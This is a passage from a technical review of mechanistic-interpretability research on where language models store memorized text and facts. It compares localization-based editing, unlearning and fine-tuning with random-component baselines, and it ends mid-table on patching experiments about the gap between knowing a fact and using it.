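Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be too imprecise to isolate one passage, or that the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. If the second explanation is true, no method can cleanly delete one passage at the neuron level. The neuron masks of Bayazit and colleagues had similar side effects, but their weight masks largely avoided them, so some of the sharing may disappear at the level of individual weights.

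Memorized text also seems to be spread over many layers. Chang and colleagues first deleted neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL. When they deleted the same total number from a single layer instead, the model's recall of the target text suffered much less. The lowest layer was the exception, but deleting neurons there impaired recall of all memorized text.

### Planted facts and learned facts

INJ shows that almost any small set of feed-forward neurons can be trained to store a sentence. Chang and colleagues chose a different random set for each of the 156 sentences, and training succeeded every time. Like the edits that worked at almost every layer of GPT-J, this shows that part of a model can store new information even if it had no special role before.

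In the same small GPT-2, the half-size circuits of Ge and colleagues failed to learn false facts despite having about 62 million weights. Here, 28,000 random weights were enough to learn a whole sentence, so a lack of trainable weights probably does not explain that failure. However, the planted sentences did not contradict anything the model had already learned, so existing knowledge may still have interfered with learning the false facts.

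INJ plants a sentence by training the model on it repeatedly while only the chosen weights can change. In pretraining, by contrast, a fact appears in different wordings among billions of other tokens, and every weight can change. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a passage word for word from knowing a fact, which should not depend on the wording. INJ tests only whether the model can recite the exact sentence.

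In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in a way that was closer to normal training. They taught two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person updated only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, updated the whole model. The training data described each person in several kinds of text and in question-and-answer form, so the models learned more than one fixed string.

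Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. A classifier trained to detect the masked weights did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.438 for chance. Even individual weights scattered at random can therefore store facts without leaving an obvious trace.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied unlearning methods, which train a model to stop revealing chosen information. For each method, they estimated the probability that a random weight from the planted set showed more sign of the change than a random weight from outside it. Chance gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored only 0.515. OracleGrad, which had access to the true mask, scored 0.915, yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well.

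Hase and colleagues had shown that editing success is a poor guide to the location that tracing finds, but the tracing itself could have been wrong. In LACUNA the location is known, and a method could still stop a model from producing a fact while changing the weights where the fact was planted and other weights almost equally.

The methods did not always erase the facts they suppressed. After the researchers trained the models on other people's details, many of the suppressed email addresses came back, most of all with MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT. OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Its advantage may not come entirely from location, because it also used a different training objective, and SimNPO resisted this retraining equally well on phone and licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues also warn that ordinary models may not store memories in such confined places. Their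 testbed can show whether a method finds a confined fact, but not whether facts learned in the usual way are confined.

Unlike INJ, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) let every weight change as the models learned the planted text. It inserted chosen passages at random into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in 0 to 256 copies. The models learn these passages much as they would any other text, but nobody knows which weights hold them. The models could forget inserted text that stopped appearing during training. In INJ, training ends as soon as the model has learned the sentence, so the planted memory is never exposed to further training.

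The Hubble models would allow a control that the mask experiments lack. An experimenter could train one mask to suppress a passage that appeared 256 times in the model's training data and another to suppress a similar passage that never appeared there. If each mask raised perplexity mainly on its target passage, such selective suppression could not be evidence of a stored memory.

### Later searches for recited text

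More recent studies disagree about where models store memorized text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) separates passages that a model recalls from those it can guess using its general language ability, and found that short-range attention connections in the last layers control exact recall. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that memorization involves the whole model but is strongest in the lower layers.

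The studies disagree partly because they searched different parts of the model. *Guess or Recall?* examined attention, Chang and colleagues searched only feed-forward neurons, and Bayazit and colleagues masked only the upper half of GPT-2. None of them could have found a memory stored outside the part they searched.

Eichin and colleagues had a wider view. They took checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia models and simulated an update on each memorized passage. For every weight they calculated how much its part of the update lowered the loss on that same passage:

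influence = −(gradient of the loss on the passage) × (amount subtracted from the weight).

A strongly negative number means that the weight helped the model memorize the passage. Many of the strongest influences were in the input embeddings, but deleting weights there damaged other text as much as the memorized passages. The researchers therefore left the embeddings unchanged and deleted the highest-scoring weights elsewhere. In Pythia-1B, deleting about 20,000 of the model's billion weights stopped it reciting the passages word for word, while the loss on control text changed by less than 0.1.

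Eichin and colleagues took this as causal evidence that they had found where the memories are stored. However, most of the deleted weights were in attention layers, and in models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head stopped the recitation. One head is unlikely to contain all those different passages. It more probably performs a step that reciting any of them requires, such as carrying information from the prompt to later positions, and the researchers describe a shared mechanism in the first layer. To show that the deleted weights store a particular passage, they would need to delete the weights chosen for that passage and check that the model can still recite the others.

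## Located components compared with random ones and with the whole model

Researchers often test a localization by editing the located components and a random set of the same size. This comparison is fair only if the edit is equally good in both places. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that with a simple edit, editing attention heads located for truthfulness worked clearly better than editing random heads, but the advantage disappeared with an edit found by training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, raised the separate problem that fine-tuning can change the circuit that the localization found.

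### Steering sixteen heads

Wang and Veitch started from an existing method, inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few attention heads while the model writes its answer. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), each of which outputs 128 numbers. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

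To locate truthfulness, they trained a probe for every head. A probe is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, that tries to tell from the head's output whether the text contains a true or a false answer. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes became the located heads. The steering vector θ_h for each head points from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and its length depends on how much the outputs vary in that direction. ITI then changes the residual stream by

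α · Σ W_h θ_h, summed over the chosen heads in a layer,

where W_h is the head's output matrix and α is the strength of the edit.

Two judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score was the product of the two ratings, so a model could not do well by declining to answer. Wang and Veitch compared the located heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The located heads scored much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

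### Why a weak edit can make a location look special

ITI calculates its steering vectors from the same outputs that the probes use. If a probe cannot separate true answers from false ones, the average outputs for the two are probably close together, and the difference between them may be mostly noise. In 128 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 9% of its length (1/√128) along any given direction, so steering with it will do little, even if another vector would work well at the same head.

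Suppose heads A and B each output two numbers, and the model favours the true answer more when A's first number or B's second number goes up. On average, true and false answers differ by 2 in A's first number and by 0.1 in B's first number. Adding that difference to a head's output makes the model favour the true answer more at A but has no effect at B, although an edit that raised B's second number would work as well as the one at A.

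Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained on pairs of true and false answers with IPO, a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer over another. Its loss for each pair is

[log( (p(true) / p₀(true)) / (p(false) / p₀(false)) ) − 1/(2τ)]²,

where p₀ is the probability in the original model. The loss is zero when the edit has multiplied the odds of the true answer over the false one by e^(1/(2τ)). They used values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to factors from 148 down to 2.7.

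To confine the edit to chosen heads, they wrote it as a rank-one change to the layer's output matrix. If o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, 4,096 numbers in total, the edit adds

(a · o) · Σ W_h b_h

to the residual stream. The vector b_h takes the place of ITI's steering vector, and a · o sets the strength, which can now vary from token to token. Training adjusts *a* and *b*, with b_h fixed at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

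This restricts only what the edit writes. The vector *a* still reads the whole layer, so the strength of an edit at a random head can depend on the output of a located head in the same layer. Keeping the strength constant would have tested location more strictly. Wang and Veitch considered this but let the strength vary because they wanted the best possible edit.

### Random heads and single heads

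When it was not restricted to particular heads, the trained edit gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. Wang and Veitch used this as the benchmark for the full model, although it trained only the attention output matrices and not the feed-forward layers. Trained edits at the 16 located heads did about as well as this benchmark. In many cases, trained edits at random heads did too, even though the same random sets had performed very poorly with ITI.

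Sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Editing one head trains only 4,224 numbers (4,096 in *a* and 128 in *b*). Five of the heads matched the full edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The other 19 fell short, so the heads are not interchangeable. But if the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would each be enough, so success at one of them cannot show that truthfulness is located there.

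Ge and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every circuit size in their GPT-2 experiment. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads benefit from a higher learning rate. They used 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. If the same is true of masks over weights, a fixed learning rate would put small circuits at a disadvantage.

The located heads kept a slight advantage on one measure, multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, though they do not consider the evidence rigorous. Most experiments on editing facts also measure the probability of a fixed answer, so location might matter slightly more there than it did for free text.

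### From truthfulness to single facts

The result for attention heads may not apply to facts. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so an edit could increase it by pushing every answer in the same direction, for example towards caution. An edit to a single fact has to leave neighbouring facts unchanged, so it needs input that identifies the subject, and fewer places in the model may provide that. However, Hase and colleagues had already found that edits to facts succeed in nearly every layer.

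Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trying to make two models, LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They divided the feed-forward layers into value vectors, the outgoing weights of single neurons. Three localization methods each chose 10% of these vectors for unlearning, and random sets of the same size served as the control. Lee and colleagues scored forgetting, with higher scores being better, when the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its starting value. LLaMA started at −20.4. Unlearning with random vectors raised its score to −14.9, while the three localization methods reached only −16.0 to −16.8. Random vectors also did best in OLMo.

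The localization methods may have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues stored the facts in a known location. They first trained each model on the answers it was supposed to keep. They then chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the answers it would later have to forget. Finally, they applied unlearning either to these vectors or to another random 10% that did not overlap with them.

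Knowing where the facts were stored made no detectable difference to unlearning. Lee and colleagues compared the vectors where the facts had been planted with a random set, using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and the smallest p-value in the 16 comparisons was 0.31. With one common method, LLaMA's score for the overall trade-off between forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. The researchers also trained each set to reproduce the feed-forward outputs that the model had before it learned the unwanted facts, and the random set did this about as well as the true one.

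This is stronger evidence about facts than the truthfulness experiment, because the location is known and the targets are specific. However, 10% of LLaMA's value vectors contain about 188 million weights, which is a large space for 400 questions and answers. A smaller set might have given a different result. The experiment also tests whether a model can stop giving an answer, which is easier than erasing it. In LACUNA, suppressed email addresses came back.

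### Circuits during fine-tuning

The edits in these comparisons target components located before any weights change. Hang Chen and colleagues (a different group from Xi Chen and colleagues, who found several GPT-2 circuits for a single task) examined what happens to the circuit during fine-tuning. Hang Chen's group fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on target tasks such as arithmetic, usually while also training on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to preserve performance on it.

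The components of their circuits were the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention head and the matrices of each feed-forward layer. For every connection between components, they measured how much the model's output changed when they replaced the signal on that connection with one from another prompt. They then used three measures:

- **Circuit distance** adds up how much the effect of each connection has changed since the start of training.
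- **Circuit stability** compares circuits from two random fifths of the task's data. It is high when both rank the connections in a similar order.
- **Circuit conflict** expresses the circuits for two tasks as logical conditions on their components and counts the smallest set of conditions that cannot all be true. A higher number means that the tasks interfere more.

Circuit distance can be large even when a circuit has not moved. If two connections have effects of 3 and 1, and training doubles both, the distance is 3 + 1 = 4, although the same connection matters most. If the effects swap to 1 and 3 instead, the distance is also 4 (2 + 2).

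With that caveat, attention changed more than the feed-forward layers in most of the experiments. The table shows four tasks in Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵. The induction task is to complete a repeated sequence, for example by predicting the second "Dursley" in a sentence, and the reversal task is to reverse a list. FEVER contains factual statements, and zsRE contains factual questions.

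| Task | Attention distance | Feed-forward distance | Attention stability | Feed-forward stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversal | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Hang Chen and colleagues associate attention circuits with skills and feed-forward circuits with knowledge. They concluded that attention circuits move during training, while feed-forward circuits mostly stay in place. A task of choosing the right gendered pronoun was an exception, with a distance of 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for feed-forward layers.

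Circuits changed even when Mistral had little left to learn. On three tasks where the researchers kept only examples that Mistral already answered correctly, the attention distance was between 0.80 and 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 on three tasks it initially did badly on. Increasing the data for one task from 500 to 100,000 examples changed the attention distance only slightly, from 1.57 to 1.50.

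The difference between attention and feed-forward layers may partly come from how the researchers divided the model. In Mistral-7B, a query matrix for one head has about 0.5 million weights, while one feed-forward matrix has about 59 million. The circuit could show a fact moving from one head to another, but it might not change if the fact moved between neurons inside the same feed-forward matrix. Circuit distance also doesn't measure plasticity, since a matrix can learn many new facts without much change in its connections to other components.

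Other work also finds that circuits change, but suggests that their components may change less than their connections. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits for three mathematical tasks and found that the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. A list of components to train might therefore stay useful for longer than a measure of change in the connections would suggest. However, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a circuit kept its function after fine-tuning but different heads performed it.

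### Training only the located components

Hang Chen and colleagues next compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral: training every component, only the 800 components in the target task's original circuit, or only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices.

Training only the located components and training only random ones both worked better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The researchers varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000. On arithmetic, accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for both located and random components at every size. They report that the located components did better at around 3,000 to 3,500, but the scores are so close that the advantage can only be small. At that size, the "circuit" includes nearly 80% of the available components.

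The scores on OpenBookQA, the task to be preserved, are harder to interpret. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, and the models scored between 0.24 and 0.27 after training on arithmetic. Differences of one or two percentage points this close to chance are weak evidence of how much knowledge survived.

Hang Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of an advantage to what they call temporal lag. In their view, the original circuit correctly identifies the components that matter before training, but as the weights change during training, the model may come to need different ones. Freezing everything outside the original circuit can prevent those components from taking on their new role.

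A simpler explanation for part of the result is that freezing most of a model helps, whichever part remains trainable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, tests this on Llama-3.2-3B with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Several methods ranked the model's components by importance, and the experimenters either removed the lowest 30% or trained only the highest 30%. The first three methods in the table find circuits, while Taylor is a standard pruning score based on gradients.

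| Ranking method | Share of accuracy kept after removal | Accuracy after training the top 30% | Accuracy after training a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| EAP | 86.6% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| Taylor | 102.7% | 69.0% | 66.3% |

The training scores come from 300 questions and one random seed, so a gap of 3 points is within sampling error. Over 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference between chosen and random weights was −0.1 percentage points. Training every weight gave similar accuracy but damaged the model's general language ability more. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.05 to 14.2–22.0, while training the chosen weights raised it to 11.6–14.1 and training random ones to 11.7–13.9. Freezing 70% of the model therefore improved stability whether the trained weights were chosen or random.

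The choice of components mattered much more for removal. Removing a random 30% left only 51.9% of the original accuracy, while removing 30% chosen by the best rankings left almost all of it. So a ranking can identify components the model needs for a task without identifying good places to train. This is the distinction between necessity and plasticity in the toy model with three weights.

When several parts of a model can do the same job, removing them one at a time can make each one seem unimportant. In GPT-2, Xi Chen and colleagues found three connections that alone gave 86.7% accuracy on the "Mary and John" task. Cutting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%.

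### Has the circuit moved, or do many places work?

Located components may do no better than random ones because the circuit has moved since it was located (temporal lag), or because many places work equally well, as Wang and Veitch object. An up-to-date localization should restore the advantage in the first case but will not help in the second.

Hang Chen and colleagues tested the second prediction by fine-tuning the whole model on arithmetic and finding the circuit afterwards. They then trained only the components of this later circuit in the original model. Accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA, which supports the idea that the original circuit was outdated.

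However, the later circuit also reflects where training had its largest effects. Its components may be the easiest to train, whether or not the task moved there. The comparison of circuit-finding methods also fits this explanation, because circuits chosen with gradients changed less during training than circuits chosen with learned masks (distances of 1.27 and 1.55 on arithmetic). Gradients at the start of training can help predict where training will make changes without showing where the model currently stores anything.

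Lee and colleagues' experiment separates the two objections more clearly. They planted the facts immediately before unlearning, so the location was up to date when unlearning began, but using it gave no advantage over random vectors. Temporal lag also cannot explain why ROME works at so many layers, since ROME changes the matrix in a single step. Lag could matter in a long series of edits, if each edit changes the circuit that the next one relies on.

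### Why localization might still help with facts

Many studies of unlearning and knowledge editing report that localization works well. *CLUE* (2025), by four of the researchers behind *Navigating by Old Maps*, found that localization-based unlearning preserved other abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning. But this comparison cannot show whether the advantage came from choosing the right weights or from changing fewer of them.

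Hang Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. Facts depend mainly on feed-forward layers, whose circuits change little during training, so a localization made beforehand is still roughly correct afterwards. They call its success an "illusion of effectiveness" because it would not extend to tasks that depend on attention. To test this, they made Mistral unlearn either biology questions from a dataset called WMDP-Bio or the induction task. Forgetting is one minus the accuracy on the unlearned task:

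| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy | Attention distance | Feed-forward distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
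| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

The results go in the predicted direction. For biology, located components beat random ones by 0.020 on forgetting and 0.016 on OpenBookQA, while for induction the differences were only 0.003 and 0.008. These gaps are small, so they are weak support for a general difference between knowledge and skills. When the target was biology, training the whole model also preserved OpenBookQA performance slightly better than training only the located components, even though the main reason for restricting an update is to protect other abilities.

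Stable feed-forward circuits are also not enough to make localization useful. Lee and colleagues, using different models and measures, found no advantage even for the feed-forward weights where they had just planted the facts.

The fine-tuning may also have changed circuits more than it normally would. In one run on the induction task without OpenBookQA, Hang Chen and colleagues trained all components, and accuracy fell from 45% to 5% after one epoch and did not recover until several epochs later. It eventually reached 88%, compared with 92% when they trained random components and 89% when they trained located ones. Large circuit distances in such a run may partly reflect damage and recovery, and gentler training might change a circuit less.

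Their appendix extends the comparison to knowledge-editing methods, but tests them on arithmetic. OpenBookQA accuracy was 0.22 after MEMIT edits and 0.23 after knowledge-neuron edits, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 after fine-tuning components chosen with gradients or circuits. All of these scores are close to guessing, and the methods differ in both where and how they change the model. The appendix therefore does not show whether the circuit for a fact moves when someone edits that fact. Testing this would require tracing the same facts before and after each edit, then comparing a second edit at the old location, the new location and a random one.

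## Where a fact goes when a model is fine-tuned on it

In the experiments with planted facts, researchers chose in advance which weights could learn the facts. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so a new fact could be stored anywhere in the model. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on made-up facts about films. They then ran each original model, but used the fine-tuned weights for only some of the words in the prompt. Using them for just the actor's name and the last word recovered almost all of the new knowledge.

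### Swapping weights token by token

Their method, dynamic weight grafting, is a kind of transplant. An ordinary transplant keeps the copied weights in place for the whole prompt. Here the choice can change with every token:

θ_c(t) = original weights of c, if γ_c(t) = 0
θ_c(t) = fine-tuned weights of c, if γ_c(t) = 1.

Here c is a component, such as the query matrix of layer 12, t is the token's position, and γ is the mask. The weights can change halfway through a prompt because a transformer can process tokens one at a time. It caches each token's attention keys and values and reuses them for later tokens.

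One of the made-up facts is that Sarah Alexander starred in a film called *The Day* with Annette O'Toole. The prompt "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with" should therefore continue with "Annette". Suppose the experimenter grafts only the first entity, which here means the actor's name:

1. The fine-tuned weights process "Sarah" and "Alexander" in every layer, and the cache saves the resulting keys and values.
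2. The original weights process "starred in a movie". These tokens can read the cache.
3. The original weights process "with" and predict the next token.

The original weights were never trained on this fact. If the prediction is "Annette", the information must have entered while the model processed the name, then reached the last token through the cache.

The reverse test grafts the fine-tuned weights only at the last token, "with". The original weights process the name, so the cache can contain information that identifies Sarah Alexander but nothing about the invented film. The fine-tuned weights have to supply "Annette" when they process "with".

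Activation patching, which includes causal tracing, copies internal states instead of weights. Suppose that in the fine-tuned model the first 11 layers raise the score of "Annette" by 4 at the word "with", and layer 12 adds 1. Copying the state after layer 12 into the original model transfers all 5 points, although layer 12 contributed only 1. The copy also overwrites everything the original model had computed at that position. Grafting layer 12 keeps the original state and adds whatever the fine-tuned layer computes from it.

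Experimenters can avoid the deletion by patching the output of a single block, as Meng and colleagues did. But that output comes from another run, in which the block received a different input. Grafting the fine-tuned block into the original model tests what the block does with the input it gets there.

### The film facts

Nief and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of film details for each of three datasets. The first paired real actors in made-up films, the second paired made-up actors in made-up films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. They used ten templates to turn each dataset into just under 10,000 training examples. Five templates resembled short articles, and the other five mostly resembled questions and answers. The models were Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion, Pythia with 2.8 billion and GPT-2 XL.

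They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the first token of the right name is among the model's five most probable next tokens. They chose this measure because the prompt has many reasonable continuations, such as "a" or the title of the film, and because a name can start with different tokens ("Rob" or "Robert").

It is a lenient measure. In one example from Gemma, with only the first entity grafted, the target "Robert" counted as correct with a probability of 1.6%, while "a" had 36.5%. Nief and colleagues also printed five random examples from Gemma with only the last token grafted. Four of them counted as correct, but the right name was the top prediction in only one. In another, "John" had a probability of 90.1% and the correct "Uta" had 0.8%.

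### Enrichment and recall

The table shows which weights processed each part of the prompt, and the results for real actors in made-up films:

| Graft | Sarah Alexander | starred in a movie | with | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entity | Fine-tuned | Original | Original | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token | Original | Original | Fine-tuned | 53% in Gemma |
| Both | Fine-tuned | Original | Fine-tuned | Full or nearly full recovery in all four |
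| Complement of both | Original | Fine-tuned | Original | Near zero in all four |
| All but the last token | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Original | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| All but the first entity | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Higher than the last token alone, except in Gemma |

The fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 100%, so the last token alone recovered about half of its accuracy.

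Nief and colleagues concluded that the models have two pathways. In *enrichment*, the model adds information about the co-star to the residual stream while it processes the actor's name, and ordinary attention carries it to the end of the prompt. This resembles the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed for older facts. In *recall*, the last token attends to a name that carries no new information, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star just before the prediction.

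The balance between the two pathways varies by model. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and enrichment was strongest in GPT-2 XL. In the other three models, grafting everything except the last token gave almost no correct answers, even though that graft includes the whole name. On this prompt, enrichment alone was almost never enough in those models, although it often helped recall. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, but the four models also differ in training data, activation functions and number of layers.

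Pythia and GPT-2 XL did much better when the graft covered "starred in a movie" as well as the last token. Nief and colleagues suggest that the models may retrieve part of the fact at these in-between words and pass it on, but they did not investigate this.

The word "with" is both the last token and the preposition that belongs to the relation, so recall might have depended on the preposition. A second prompt, "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Sarah Alexander? A: An actor named", separates the two roles. The results were similar, so recall depends on the token being last, not on it being the preposition. When the prompt also included the film's title, grafting the title alone did not produce the co-star, but grafting it along with the last token worked better than grafting the last token alone in every model.

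The other two datasets gave similar results. One of them, the shuffled casts, can contradict what a model has already learned, so new and conflicting facts seem to use the same two pathways. Milder fine-tuning, with a tenth of the learning rate and ordinary text mixed in, also gave the same pattern, but each pathway was weaker alone. The intensity of the training may therefore partly explain why one pathway was sometimes enough.

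Recall might also score well because grafting the last token makes the model favour actors from the training data in general, so that its five guesses sometimes include the right first name. This is unlikely to account for the 53%, given the number of different names. Grafting from a model trained on the same actors in different pairings would show how much this effect contributes.

### Which components recall the fact

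To see which weights are used to recall the co-star, Nief and colleagues needed a model that had learned the format of the task but couldn't give the answer. They used the "reversal curse", in which a model trained only on sentences that put Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett usually can't name Cruise when the prompt starts with Hartnett. They trained one model on a single order and another on both, then moved components from the second model into the first at the last token.

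In Gemma and Llama, moving the attention output matrix and the feed-forward layers recovered nearly as much as moving all the attention and feed-forward weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. The output matrix, the last part of VO, mattered because moving only the feed-forward layers lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Both feed-forward matrices were needed for good results.

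Another experiment combined three models. The original model processed most of the prompt. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the query, key and value weights came from a model trained on similar sentences about other people, and only the output matrix and feed-forward layers came from the model that had learned the tested facts. When the attention weights at the actor's name also came from the model trained on other people, top-5 accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama.

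In this experiment, no weights trained on the tested facts processed the actor's name. The co-star must therefore have come from the output matrices and feed-forward layers at the last token, which makes the result the clearest evidence for recall. The attention weights at the name presumably helped the last token identify the actor, perhaps by combining the first name and surname. Feed-forward weights from the same model did not help in this way.

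The paper's later version, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, describes the final step as "entity-specific extraction" in the feed-forward networks of the last layers. The output matrix also made a large difference, so this does not show that the feed-forward layers hold the whole fact. The result is also limited to recall in two models, and enrichment may depend on different components.

### Films from Wikipedia

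Templates make the task unusually regular, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus five rewritten versions of each article. Grafting the first entity and the last token again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while grafting all the other tokens instead did no better than the original model.

Each pathway alone was weaker than it had been with the invented films, and the researchers reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-5. The order of names in an article may affect the results, and Gemma may already have learned something about the films from announcements before their release. The sample of twenty films is also small. The test supports the claim that the two positions together are important, but it is much weaker evidence on whether either is enough without the other.

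### What the complement test adds

Edits succeed at so many layers partly because gradient descent can search for whatever change works at each one. Grafting avoids part of this problem because its weight changes come from ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and aren't optimized for the position under test. The experimenter only decides where in the prompt to use them.

Using the fine-tuned weights at every position except the name and the last token did not produce the new answer, a negative result that the editing experiments lacked. The model therefore needs the fine-tuned weights at the name, the last token or both.

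However, this complement is a set of positions, not parameters, and the same matrices process every token. If one feed-forward matrix contains everything the model learned about Sarah Alexander, a graft that covers only "starred in a movie" still includes that matrix, but the matrix does not receive the input that would retrieve the fact. The test shows where in the prompt the model uses its new weights, but not in which layers, because every layer may have changed and grafting a whole position includes all of them.

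One position does not necessarily mean one layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg repeatedly patched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to find the smallest set of layers that could compute a fact from its subject's representation. These sets often skipped layers, and several different sets could compute the same fact.

The computation at the last token may retrieve the co-star, but it also has to determine what kind of word comes next. In GPT-2 XL, after the complement was grafted, the top predictions were words such as "her", "his" and "John". The original weights may have failed partly because they did not favor actors' names as the next word. One could check this by using weights trained on other films at the last token and weights trained on the tested facts everywhere else. If the model then gave the right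 answers, the weights used at the last token would need training on the task but not on the tested facts.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

The film tests ask for a co-star in much the same way as the training text. A model that passes them may still fail a question that requires combining the fact with another one. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call this the "Knowing–Using Gap". (Lu Dai's group is not the one that introduced knowledge neurons.)

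They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could answer no more than about 6% of a sample of direct questions about these facts. Fine-tuning then taught them single facts such as these:

- A gene expressed in the embryo is IGFBP3.
- A drug that targets IGFBP3 is Mecasermin.

To answer a *chaining* question, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo, the model has to find IGFBP3 without being given its name, then find the drug. An *intersection* question asks for something that two facts share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. This is easier because the answer is often the one the model learned for each drug separately.

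Lu Dai and colleagues measured the gap in two ways:

accuracy gap = accuracy on the learned facts − accuracy on the combined questions
time lag = epochs until combined questions succeed − epochs until the model knows the facts.

The lag excludes facts that the model never learned to use. Across six Qwen and Llama models, recall of the single facts was 97% to 100% and intersection accuracy was 77% to 98%, but accuracy on chaining questions was only 5% to 18%. Larger models did not close the gap. Even when each fact had its own 30-epoch run of full fine-tuning, chaining accuracy did not exceed 61%.

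### Moving a fact to another layer

A model could fail at chaining because it lacks the information, or because the information does not reach the layers that would use it. Lu Dai and colleagues tested the second possibility with *self-patching*. They ran the model on a chaining question, saved the residual stream at the tokens of the starting entity ("embryo" in the example), and copied it from one layer into another at the same tokens. They measured how much this changed the model's score.

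Unlike causal tracing, this method doesn't need a run in which the model answers correctly, so it works on questions the model gets wrong. Trying every pair of source and target layers gives a square map. Cells on the diagonal show the result of copying a state to its own layer, which changes nothing.

Lu Dai and colleagues followed two facts through training. At first no patch helped. Once the model had memorized the facts, some patches between different layers produced the right answer, while the unpatched model still failed. These successful patches then spread across the map. For one fact they reached the diagonal, and the model began to answer without help, but for the other they never got that far. The researchers think training stalled because a memorized fact produces almost no loss, and therefore almost no gradient. Two facts illustrate this idea but can't establish how often it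 happens.

The main test covered 1,000 facts and used the most effective layers for patching. Chaining accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, to between 18% and 54%. For the three Qwen models, on the biomedical facts, they also tried patching in a state from an unrelated fact and asking the model to reason step by step:

| Chaining accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
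| No intervention | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| State from an unrelated fact | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
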